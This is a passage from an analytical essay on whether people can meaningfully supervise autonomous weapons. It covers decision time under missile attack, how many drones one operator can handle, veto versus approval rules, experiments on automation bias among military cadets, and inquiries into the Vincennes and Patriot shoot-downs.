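| First seen at | Time to impact | Latest time to fire, after first sight | Time left for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km | 60 seconds | 50 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 30 km | 30 seconds | 20 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 15 km | 15 seconds | 5 seconds | None |

Doubling the range quadruples the operator's time, while halving it leaves no time for anyone to approve the shot, whatever the rules require.

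Even ten seconds is probably too short for careful thought. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, allow a few seconds for communication and a few minutes for a person to think. This ship would have to detect the missile 200 kilometres away to give its operator three minutes to think.

### How many machines one person can supervise

People have even less time for each decision when they supervise several machines. Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise before some wait too long for attention. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a way to estimate it in 2003. They compared a robot's neglect time, which is how long it can work acceptably without attention, with the interaction time an operator needs to get it working properly again:

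*fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

If an operator can ignore a drone for 60 seconds and must then attend to it for 10, each drone takes up 10 seconds in every 70. One operator can therefore supervise seven of them (60 ÷ 10 + 1).

This is only true if every drone gets attention as soon as it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, pointed out that people solve complex problems one at a time, so the other machines have to queue. Operators may also take a while to notice that a machine needs help. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time to the formula:

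*fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1*

Ten seconds of waiting reduces the number of drones in the example from seven to four (60 ÷ 20 + 1).

Cummings and Mitchell measured how long aircraft waited for their operator in a simulation in which 12 people each supervised four aircraft attacking enemy air defences. Including these waiting times reduced the estimated fan-out, the number of aircraft one person can supervise, by between 36 and 67 per cent, depending on how the software helped the operator. The reduction was 36 per cent with the most automated version of the software, in which the aircraft armed and fired their weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Most of the waiting occurred because operators had not noticed a problem. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough.

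Cummings and Mitchell describe their formula as an upper limit on how many machines someone could control, not a prediction. An operator supervising seven drones in the first example would never have a free moment. According to earlier studies they cite, performance deteriorates when operators are busy more than 70 per cent of the time, and five of these drones would already keep an operator busier than that. The formulas also use averages, but in an attack several drones may well find something at once. If all seven did, the last would wait a minute.

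Engineers measure neglect time by how well the machine performs its task, but a drone can search a village efficiently while children walk into the area. For meaningful control of a weapon, neglect time should end when the situation may have changed enough to alter the operator's judgement. If that takes 15 seconds in a busy street, one person can supervise only two drones, even with no waiting.

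### A thousand targets in a day

People who review lists of targets can run short of time too. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours has 86 seconds for each. Twenty people working in parallel have about 29 minutes for each, but keeping twenty people at work for 24 hours takes 60 people on eight-hour shifts. If there are only 20 people and each works one shift, they have less than ten minutes per target.

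Extra reviewers help only with work they can divide. If one commander has to approve every strike, they still have 86 seconds for each, however many analysts prepared the files. Somebody also has to notice when two strikes that seem acceptable separately would together cut off a hospital's water and electricity. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo studied teams of operators who shared a group of robots, and their simulations suggested that people may be more effective when they work below their maximum capacity. An armed force that plans to use all 29 minutes leaves no time for coordination or difficult cases.

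Reviewing targets before the campaign leaves much more time for the rest. If staff had already reviewed 800 of the targets in earlier months, a single reviewer would have about seven minutes for each of the other 200. However, files go out of date, and a family may have moved into what used to be a barracks. Rechecking each of the 800 for 30 seconds would take almost seven hours and leave about five minutes for each new target.

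Dividing the length of a campaign, such as the strikes on Iran, by the number of targets does not show how long anyone spent on each one. An investigator would also need to know when staff first reviewed each target and what they could still find out on the day of the attack. A half-minute check might confirm that a building is still standing, but it probably would not show who is inside.

### Approvals and vetoes

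When an operator runs out of time, a weapon that needs approval holds its fire, but one that attacks unless vetoed will go ahead.

Suppose all seven drones find a possible target at the same moment, and the operator has 30 seconds to respond. Checking each target takes ten seconds, so the operator can check only three. The other four drones do nothing under an approval rule, but under a veto rule they attack targets that nobody has looked at. Likewise, if the enemy jams the link or the operator is still unsure when the time runs out, the drones do nothing under an approval rule and attack under a veto rule.

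People may also hesitate to use a veto, which would weaken it further. S. Kate Devitt, whose 2023 chapter introduced "meaningful human command", predicts that operators who cannot keep up with a system will feel powerless. They may then avoid intervening, even when things seem to be going badly, because they do not want the blame.

A veto is easier to defend than an approval rule on a ship under missile attack, where the crew may die if an operator responds too late. An operator who approves everything within two seconds is also no better than the button-presser in Article 36's example. But an approval rule at least makes a shortage of time visible, because a backlog of targets builds up. Under a veto rule, the attacks continue at full speed, and commanders may not realise that nobody is checking them.

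### Escalation before leaders can act

Automation on both sides could leave political leaders with too little time as well. Altmann and Sauer imagine a crisis in which two countries have drone swarms deployed close to each other. Each side's software has to respond to signs of an attack within a fraction of a second, because a swarm that waits may be destroyed. One side's software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and opens fire. The other side's software then correctly detects an attack and fires back. If each reaction takes half a second, there could be 20 in ten seconds, before an operator has finished reporting the first. Altmann and Sauer argue that nobody could test such an interaction beforehand, and that rivals are unlikely to share the software a test would require.

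Something similar has happened in commerce. In 2011, the pricing algorithms of two booksellers on Amazon reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. High-speed trading algorithms contributed to the "flash crash" on the New York Stock Exchange in May 2010, when share prices collapsed until "circuit breakers" suspended trading.

Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no circuit breakers to stop a "flash war". The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania has proposed creating them, as automatic limits on military AI when a conflict becomes too intense. But unlike a stock exchange, which can use circuit breakers to stop everyone trading at once, a government can stop only its own weapons, and may regret having installed the circuit breaker if the enemy's weapons keep firing.

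During the Cold War, officers had longer to check whether an alarm was false, because ballistic missiles took between 10 and 30 minutes to arrive. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, recalls the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when the early-warning system showed an American nuclear attack. Petrov correctly reported a malfunction.

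There is little evidence yet of how likely a flash war would be. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes an exploratory war game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. This result makes the scenario more plausible, but a single game cannot show how often it would happen.

Horowitz argues that AI could affect nuclear crises in either direction. Leaders who fear a very fast defeat might authorise commanders in advance to launch nuclear weapons. But software that detects a launch sooner could give leaders more time to think. Both are possible because faster processing gives a person more time to decide only if the armed force does not use the time saved to fire sooner.

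Supervisors also have more time when the two sides are far apart. Software that reacts in a millisecond does little to shorten an attack by a missile that takes half an hour to arrive. Even when two swarms fight at close range, they may destroy only machines, and leaders who hear about it ten minutes later can still choose not to retaliate. That choice would be harder if the swarms had damaged something vital, such as a nuclear command post.

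### Deciding in advance

The main reply to these calculations is that people can do their thinking before the weapon starts. Wood's commander does this by keeping an anti-tank weapon away from building sites. Devitt proposes a more formal procedure, the "advance control directive", modelled on patients' advance care directives.

Before an operation, a commander would rehearse it in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They would slow down a fast engagement to examine each decision, and speed up a long undersea patrol so that they did not lose concentration. The directive would then record the missions and conditions the commander had authorised, the legal obligations, the risks the commander was willing to take, and who was responsible for what. It would also require the machine to keep records for later review. Devitt argues that any justified autonomous weapon should have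 a directive, but does not argue that any particular weapon is justified.

A commander who authorised an attack in advance would have time to deliberate and take legal advice, and investigators would know who had authorised what. But the commander would be judging a type of situation rather than the actual one, because some of the relevant facts would not exist yet.

Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent is discouraging. Plenty of evidence shows that advance care directives often make no difference to the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change in ways nobody discussed. Devitt replies that machines can have narrower tasks and will not change their minds about what the commander authorised. That is reassuring about machines exceeding their orders, but not about orders that no longer fit the situation. A doctor can consult the family when a directive does not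 fit, but a munition without a data link cannot consult anyone. Patients also sign directives about their own treatment, while the people living near a target have not agreed to the commander's orders.

Rehearsal has limits as well. Wiener expected that machines for "push-button war" would have to learn from war games, because nobody could give them enough experience of real war. He warned that if the rules for winning the game differed from what a country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of the country's survival. Commanders who practise in simulation could make a similar mistake if the simulated villagers never behave unexpectedly.

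Limits on area, duration and target type are simpler than a full directive, and they work by reducing how much can change. The limit on duration is especially important. A car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers less than 700 metres in one minute and 80 kilometres in two hours. Before a one-minute attack, a commander therefore needs to know about traffic within 700 metres of the target area, which a single drone might show. Before a two-hour search, the commander would need to know about traffic across an entire region. A limit on target type can exclude buses as targets, but it cannot protect the passengers of a bus that stops beside a permitted target.

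A person who sets these limits exercises real control, but gives up the ability to respond to anything the limits do not cover, such as a ceasefire that begins or an ambulance that arrives while the weapon is in the air.

Software could restore some of this ability. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that would check a machine's legal authority at the time of each act, under the law then in force. In a weapon, a similar check could call off an attack when the camera detects a red cross on an ambulance, faster than any operator could. But somebody has to think of the rule beforehand, and the software has to recognise the ambulance even if mud covers its markings.

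### Missions that need machine speed

A useful test of whether a mission needs machine speed is what would happen if the decision took ten minutes longer. By then, an incoming missile would have hit the ship, and a mortar shell would have landed on the base. In 2016, Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defence, said that the United States would delegate lethal authority only for "things that go faster than human reaction time". His examples, which Altmann and Sauer quote, were cyber and electronic warfare.

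A barracks, on the other hand, will still be there in ten minutes. A mobile rocket launcher is a harder case because it may drive away. Waiting could lose the attackers their chance to strike it, but it doesn't endanger their lives unless the launcher is about to fire.

Commanders may have good reasons to strike many targets quickly, for example to destroy an enemy's air defences before their crews can move them. But an attacker who chooses when the campaign begins can usually spend longer preparing for it, so a shortage of review time on the first day is partly the attacker's own doing.

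Companies also sell speed. Devitt notes that the defence industry promotes "kill chain acceleration", and that the American company Anduril advertises its Lattice software as letting troops move "with machine speed". Designers could instead make machines slower. Olsen and Goodrich observe that a slower robot can go longer without attention, although they consider this a poor solution when the aim is to arrive quickly. Slowing down might still be worthwhile for a drone searching a village.

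In a fight between two swarms, each side needs machine speed only because the other has it. Robert Work accepted that the United States might have to reconsider its restraint if a rival delegated more to machines. Governments could avoid some of this pressure by agreeing to keep their swarms apart. If the swarms were 30 kilometres apart, a drone flying at 100 metres a second would take five minutes to cross the gap, which is long enough for a telephone call. Altmann and Sauer considered an agreement to limit encounters between swarms, but doubted that any country able to build such weapons would accept the loss of military capability.

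## Experiments on people who supervise machines

A supervisor with plenty of time can still approve the wrong target. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial plants and aircraft, explains why. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to watch the automation and take over when it fails. But people can't watch closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens, and they lose the skills needed to take over. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the most investment in training its operators.

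In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested students in a simple flight simulator. Everyone had instruments that were always correct, and some students also had an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed problems it had not flagged (errors of omission) and followed its bad advice even though the instruments contradicted it (errors of commission). Mary Cummings applied these findings to weapons in a 2004 paper on software for urgent tasks such as redirecting missiles in flight, and argued that once a computer offers an answer, people tend to stop looking for evidence against it.

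Few experiments had tested military personnel until several were published in 2025 and 2026. Most of their results are more encouraging than the older work would suggest.

### Cadets identifying aircraft

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

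In the easier rounds with AI advice, the advice led cadets to switch to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, and civilians 9 per cent. Those figures seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time, which would be a much bigger problem, but this figure is probably too high. It is meant to cover only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, and they count 516 such rounds for the cadets. But the 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four in nine of those came with AI advice, so there were only about 524 rounds with any AI advice. The 45 per cent therefore seems to include many people who were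 right the first time and kept their answer because the AI agreed.

The comparison does not prove that West Point's training caused the difference. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice against the civilians' 52 per cent. But the cadets responded sensibly to evidence about their adviser. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in training. For the civilians, the description made almost no difference.

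### Shooting a man with a camera

Australian cadets paid even less attention to AI. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, asked 54 trainee officers to protect a patrol with a remotely operated gun. In video clips of about 20 seconds, a stranger approached and produced either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera. Some clips had labels that imitated the output of image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels had no significant effect on whether the cadets shot. The researchers suspected that the clips were too clear for anyone to need help, so they blurred them for another 27 cadets, but the labels still had no significant effect.

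Wrong labels did not mislead the cadets much, but correct ones did not help them much either, although they needed help. The estimated chance of a correct decision was 94 per cent when a man in military clothing held a rifle, but only 32 per cent when he held an unusually shaped camera, which means that about two-thirds of the cadets would have shot him. With blurred footage, that share rose to four-fifths.

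Cadets said they stopped trusting the labels once they had seen a wrong one. They also remained confident in their own decisions, including the bad ones. The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and some cadets complained that it didn't feel urgent. Still, its results are a reason not to assume that a person and a machine will correct each other's mistakes.

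### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The largest of these studies, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), used a replica of a decision-support system that a military had used for targeting. In two experiments, it tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026). Shereshevsky, one of the three researchers who ran the study, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if the strike would do a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no automation bias.

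This is good evidence that military personnel do not automatically defer to a computer. But people can trust software less than they trust an intelligence officer and still trust it more than it deserves. To find out whether people supervise software well, researchers need to know how often those people reject its bad recommendations and accept its good ones. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. It does not disprove reports from Gaza of operators approving targets in 20 seconds, since people may behave differently when they have a long list to get through.

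### Advice about whose lives to save

These experiments mostly concerned facts, such as whether a man was holding a rifle. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied advice about values. For three months, 62 American cadets worked in a simulated command centre with either a humanoid robot or a human adviser. They then chose among five options in an imaginary war. The options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians (six million deaths) to the reverse (four million deaths).

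After the cadets had chosen, the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, and 30 of them changed their answer. The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed it again. Sixteen ended up with their original answer. The robot and the human were about equally persuasive. After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human.

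The cadets therefore showed no special deference to machines, but they changed their minds about the value of civilian lives even though the adviser had told them nothing new. Some might have done so only because they were asked again, and the experiment cannot rule this out because every cadet received advice. If the effect is real, whoever sets an AI adviser's priorities could influence the proportionality judgements of many officers, although each officer would still formally make the decision.

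### Random advice about whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) got much more worrying results in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In their first experiment, 135 people played drone operators after being reminded that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot, in the room or on a screen, then agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

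When the robot disagreed, people changed their identification 58 per cent of the time. They also reversed their initial judgement on whether to fire in 62 per cent of these cases. Their first answers had been right 72 per cent of the time, but after the robot disagreed, only 54 per cent of their final answers were right, which is close to chance. The robot's agreement was also harmful, because it made people more confident without giving them any information. The robot's physical presence made no difference. In a second experiment with virtual robots, people again changed their minds in most cases, and trusted the most humanlike robot slightly more than the least humanlike one.

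Participants did not follow the robot blindly, as they were more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one. If they had been equally likely to abandon either, their accuracy would have fallen to about 46 per cent. People who kept their answer had also been more confident in it (66 out of 100) than those who changed it (49).

Changing an uncertain answer was not obviously foolish. The robot had introduced itself as a fallible partner that could process images, and participants never learned whether any answer was right, so they could not discover that its advice was random. Their mistake was to assume, without evidence, that the robot was better than they were. Real operators may make the same mistake if their commanders don't tell them how often a system is wrong.

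The Australian cadets, by contrast, could look at the man on the screen and see that some of the labels were wrong. The two experiments differed in many other ways, but the results suggest that people rely on a machine most when they cannot check its advice. In targeting, an operator with a clear picture can look for a rocket launcher, but one who receives the name of a suspected fighter, based on thousands of phone records, has much less to check. Human approval may therefore offer the least protection where governments most need it.

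### A little knowledge of AI

The civilians in the West Point comparison came from a larger study by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They gave the same aircraft task to 9,000 adults across all nine countries, which included the United States, China and Russia. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to judge it about right. The table gives the estimated chance that someone would change their answer after AI advice, depending on their background in AI:

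| Measure of background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, such as having read about AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge, from two quiz questions | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience of programming or using AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The pattern fits the prediction, but the experiment is weaker evidence of automation bias than it seems. Even in the practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, people correctly identified an average of only 2.65 aircraft out of five, when guessing would have given 2.5. People who are nearly guessing have good reason to take advice, and the percentages also include those who changed a wrong answer to a right one. The right-hand column is uncertain too, because only 25 people in the whole study answered both quiz questions correctly.

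Horowitz and Kahn also did not assign anyone to learn about AI, so the people who knew more may have differed in other ways. Still, an armed force should not assume that a one-hour introduction to AI is better than nothing. It could give operators enough confidence to rely on a system but not enough knowledge to notice its mistakes.

### One commander and a hundred robots

Under its OFFSET programme, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA tested swarms of flying and ground robots outdoors, at US Army sites built for training in urban combat. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied the workload of the swarm commanders. According to Oregon State University, a commander directed the swarm by choosing a "play", as a quarterback does in American football, rather than by steering each vehicle, and could then make small adjustments.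 Every ten minutes, commanders reported their workload and how stressed or tired they were. In the last exercise, which involved more than 100 vehicles, they also wore sensors that recorded physical signs of workload.

In Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams says the commanders' estimated workload often rose above the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time. They still completed their missions, often in difficult temperatures and wind.

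This is far more than the seven drones one person could supervise in the fan-out example, because a single play directs many robots and the commander does not have to attend to each one. But a play such as searching a block of buildings involves very few decisions, while a swarm searching for people to attack may require a separate judgement about each person. A few minutes of overload would also matter a great deal if several robots had found possible targets at the time. The trials therefore do not show that a person who can direct 100 robots could also judge 100 attacks.

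Directing a swarm can take more than one person. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, which divided its people into five roles. The swarm commander followed the overall situation without giving the robots orders directly. An operator turned the mission plan into tactics for the swarm, and an engineer monitored the network and the condition of individual robots. The other two roles covered work in the field. If a government promises that "a human" will supervise a swarm, it may be unclear which of these people it means.

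Swarms also change size as robots break down or reinforcements arrive. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 online volunteers seven-second clips of between four and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the volunteers had to report its colour and rate their mental workload. After the swarm shrank slightly, their workload tended to stay higher than if the swarm had been that size all along. Small changes had little effect on accuracy, but people did worse after the swarm suddenly grew by eight or more drones. The samples were small, and software could easily report a missing drone, but the results suggest that the number of machines someone can supervise depends partly on what they were doing a moment earlier, which a formula based on averages leaves out.

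### People who overrule good advice

Supervisors can also trust a machine too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when the algorithm was better, and called this algorithm aversion. The Australian cadets reacted similarly after the first wrong label.

Algorithm aversion seems to increase with the stakes. Filiz's *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion* describes an experiment in which people rejected an algorithm more often when the decision had more serious consequences, and so were less likely to succeed when it mattered most. Expertise does not necessarily reduce this aversion. Collins's *Algorithm aversion* summarises a 2019 study by Jennifer Logg and colleagues in which experienced professionals relied less on an algorithm's advice than lay people did, and made less accurate forecasts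 as a result.

This complicates the case for keeping a person in the loop, because a person improves the result only by overruling the machine when it is wrong. Suppose software correctly identifies 95 out of 100 vehicles as either military or civilian. A supervisor who overrules its answers at random will, on average, spoil 19 correct answers for every mistake fixed.

But wrongly approving an attack, which may kill civilians, is worse than wrongly cancelling one, which usually means losing a target. The Israeli participants were most reluctant to rely on software when a strike would do a lot of collateral damage. That may be irrational if the software is more accurate than the intelligence officers, but attackers are also legally required to be careful in such strikes. Calling this reluctance a bias assumes that the only aim is to be right as often as possible.

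### Ways to improve supervision

**Explanations.** In the Israeli study, participants no longer preferred human intelligence officers when they received more detailed information. According to the abstract, they also evaluated the software's recommendations more thoughtfully. This helps if the software is good, but an explanation can also make a bad recommendation more convincing. According to a 2025 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. The review found that the most effective designs get people to check the machine's output themselves.

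**Deciding first, or waiting.** In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that make people think before they rely on an AI. In one, people made a decision before seeing the advice. In another they had to wait for the advice, and in a third they saw it only on request. In an experiment with 199 people, who were asked to choose healthier ingredients for meals, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. Deciding first is not enough on its own, since Holbrook and colleagues' participants also gave an answer before they heard from the robot. It probably helps only people who have enough information to form a well-founded view.

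**Accountability.** In another flight-simulator experiment in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students showed less automation bias when they knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This supports making someone answerable for each attack, provided that they are answerable for getting it right. A commander who praises a crew for processing 200 targets in a shift is holding them to account for the number of targets instead.

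Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the West Point results suggest training could reduce automation bias in the military. The best test would be to assign cadets at random to take a course or not, and then give both groups the same task. Instructors could also show trainees the machine's typical mistakes. But in the Australian experiment, cadets who had seen one wrong label also distrusted the correct ones, which suggests that trainees would also need to learn when a system fails.

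**Showing uncertainty.** The West Point cadets relied more on advisers that had undergone extensive testing, so a general description of a system's reliability can help people decide how much to rely on it. But that description does not show whether the system is right about a particular target. In 2020, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that showing a confidence score for each recommendation helped people judge when to trust an AI. But the participants' decisions did not become more accurate, perhaps because they had little information that the AI lacked. An operator who sees a low score still needs another source of information, such as a second camera.

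A more accurate machine can make its supervisors worse at catching its mistakes. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. There may still be fewer mistakes overall. If software is wrong about ten targets in 100 and its supervisor catches half of the mistakes, five get through. If better software is wrong about two and the supervisor catches neither, only two get through. But in the second case the supervisor has prevented no mistakes, so a government could not honestly describe that person as a safeguard.

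### Real stakes, long shifts and orders

Nobody could have died in these experiments. West Point cadets received a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of their course marks for completing a survey that took about 12 minutes. Holbrook and colleagues' participants did take their task seriously enough to be more reluctant to switch from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian". Real danger to civilians might make people more careful still, as Filiz's results suggest. Danger to their own side could have the opposite effect, because an operator who believes a missile is about to hit the ship has a strong reason to accept whatever the computer recommends.

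The experiments were also too short to show what happens when supervision becomes routine. The cadets in Tossell and colleagues' study spent three months with their advisers but were tested on only one dilemma at the end, which could not show whether they had become less attentive. Bainbridge's half-hour limit applies to a single stretch of watching, while a targeting cell may work night shifts for months. Over that time, operators might become complacent because the software is nearly always right, or they might learn its weaknesses and supervise it better.

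People who work with a machine might also learn its mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI on a classification task kept making the same kind of error after the AI stopped helping them. They even applied the bias to ambiguous cases. This is some of the clearest evidence for the loss of judgement that Crogan and Vallor fear, although it comes from a brief laboratory task. An armed force therefore cannot be sure that switching the software off will restore independent judgement.

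Most participants worked alone, and no superior was waiting for an answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that an armed force could instruct its personnel to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who obeyed would make the same mistakes as one with automation bias, but better training would not prevent them. Kahn and colleagues suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory. Researchers could, for example, have a commander demand 50 approved targets by the evening and see whether the team checks each one less carefully.

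Armed forces could also test their own operators at work. Airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice them. During exercises, a targeting cell could similarly receive occasional files on people or buildings that its commanders know to be civilian. The share of these files that operators approved as targets in their first week and in their twentieth would be better evidence of human control than the results of a 12-minute experiment.

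## Inquiries into shoot-downs by automated air defences

Air defence crews have supervised fast automated weapons in combat since the 1980s, facing the danger and fatigue that experiments leave out. When a crew shoots down the wrong aircraft, investigators can sometimes compare what its members believed with what the computers recorded. They could do this for the Iranian airliner that the cruiser USS Vincennes destroyed in 1988, and to a lesser extent for the two friendly jets that American Patriot batteries destroyed in 2003. The evidence about Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, shot down over Tehran in 2020, is weaker because Iran investigated its own forces.

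### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The ship's Aegis combat system connected its radar, computers and missiles and could automate much of an engagement, but the captain, Will Rogers, turned the firing key himself. Two missiles hit the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

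Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team reconstructed the flight from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony:

| Local time | Distance from ship | Recorded altitude | In the control room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 87 km | Taking off | The radar detects the aircraft |
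| 10:20 | 63 km | 6,160 feet | An operator reports a code used by Iranian F-14 fighters |
| 10:21 | 54 km | 7,000 feet | The ship tells its headquarters that it will fire at 37 km unless the aircraft turns away |
| 10:22 | 37 km | 10,000 feet | The captain decides to wait |
| 10:23 | 30 km | 11,230 feet | Crew members start reporting that the aircraft is descending |
| 10:24 | 19 km | 12,950 feet | The first missile leaves the ship |

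Aegis recorded the airliner climbing steadily throughout. The crew, not the system, had to identify the type of aircraft. Aircraft answer a radio query with a code, and the airliner was sending an ordinary civilian one. But when an operator selected the airliner on his screen, his code reader kept querying the area at Bandar Abbas instead of following the aircraft. The reader briefly showed a military code, which Fogarty thought could have come from an aircraft on the ground there. Aegis never attached that code to the airliner, but the crew did, and the operator announced an F-14.

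The crew member who most insistently reported a descent had a console that showed the aircraft climbing. The captain's air defence adviser had the altitude on a small display but passed on the report without checking it. The large screens the captain was watching could not show altitude, and he was focused mostly on the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship had turned so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks.

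A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, in which people who are convinced they face an attack unconsciously distort the evidence to fit. Fogarty also thought that someone might have mistaken the aircraft's distance, which was falling, for its altitude. In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding puts more of the blame on the system's design. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, had argued in the 1970s for an indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without one, operators had to compare altitude readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during a battle.

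Ding also discusses a possible mix-up of track numbers. The Vincennes first labelled the airliner 4474, but Aegis may have switched it to 4131, a number from another ship. The number 4474 then belonged to an American aircraft landing on a carrier, so anyone who asked about it would have got the wrong aircraft. Fogarty ruled out a related fault in the data link between ships. But his timeline shows that at 10:22 an operator called up 4474 for five seconds and got an aircraft about 200 kilometres away.

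### What the captain could have done

Seven minutes and eight seconds passed between detection and impact. The captain knew about the aircraft for about three minutes and 40 seconds before deciding to fire, and General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry, estimated that he really had less than a minute to decide. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision.

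The captain of the USS Vincennes could have held fire, as he had when the aircraft was 37 kilometres away. An officer had stood up and told him that it might be commercial, and he had raised his hand to acknowledge the warning. The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 33 kilometres from the Vincennes, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat. His decision was easier because its course would not bring it as close to his ship.

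The reviewers disagreed about whether the correct altitude would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, considered this unlikely, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked the ship. Crowe also pointed out that even without the F-14 label, the crew would have treated the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile".

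If Crowe is right, better data alone might not have prevented the shoot-down. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi aircraft had hit an American frigate, the USS Stark, the year before. An airliner flying towards the ship therefore had to answer radio warnings to show that it was not a threat. Fogarty concluded that its pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency, and that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

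The crew's version also became the government's first public account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe announced that the aircraft had been diving outside its normal air corridor, but Fogarty found that it had been climbing within the corridor.

Nobody was punished. Crist gave the air defence adviser a letter of censure, but the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, ordered it withdrawn. Crowe held Iran principally responsible for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. Ding counts more than 70 references to the captain in the official report and none to RCA. The United States later paid the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability, according to The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents.

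Fogarty recommended letting the large screens show altitude and making the code reader follow the selected aircraft. Both changes would have helped the captain make better use of the time he had, without giving him more.

### The Patriot and the Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The symbol on the battery crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. They queried the aircraft electronically, got no reply, and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

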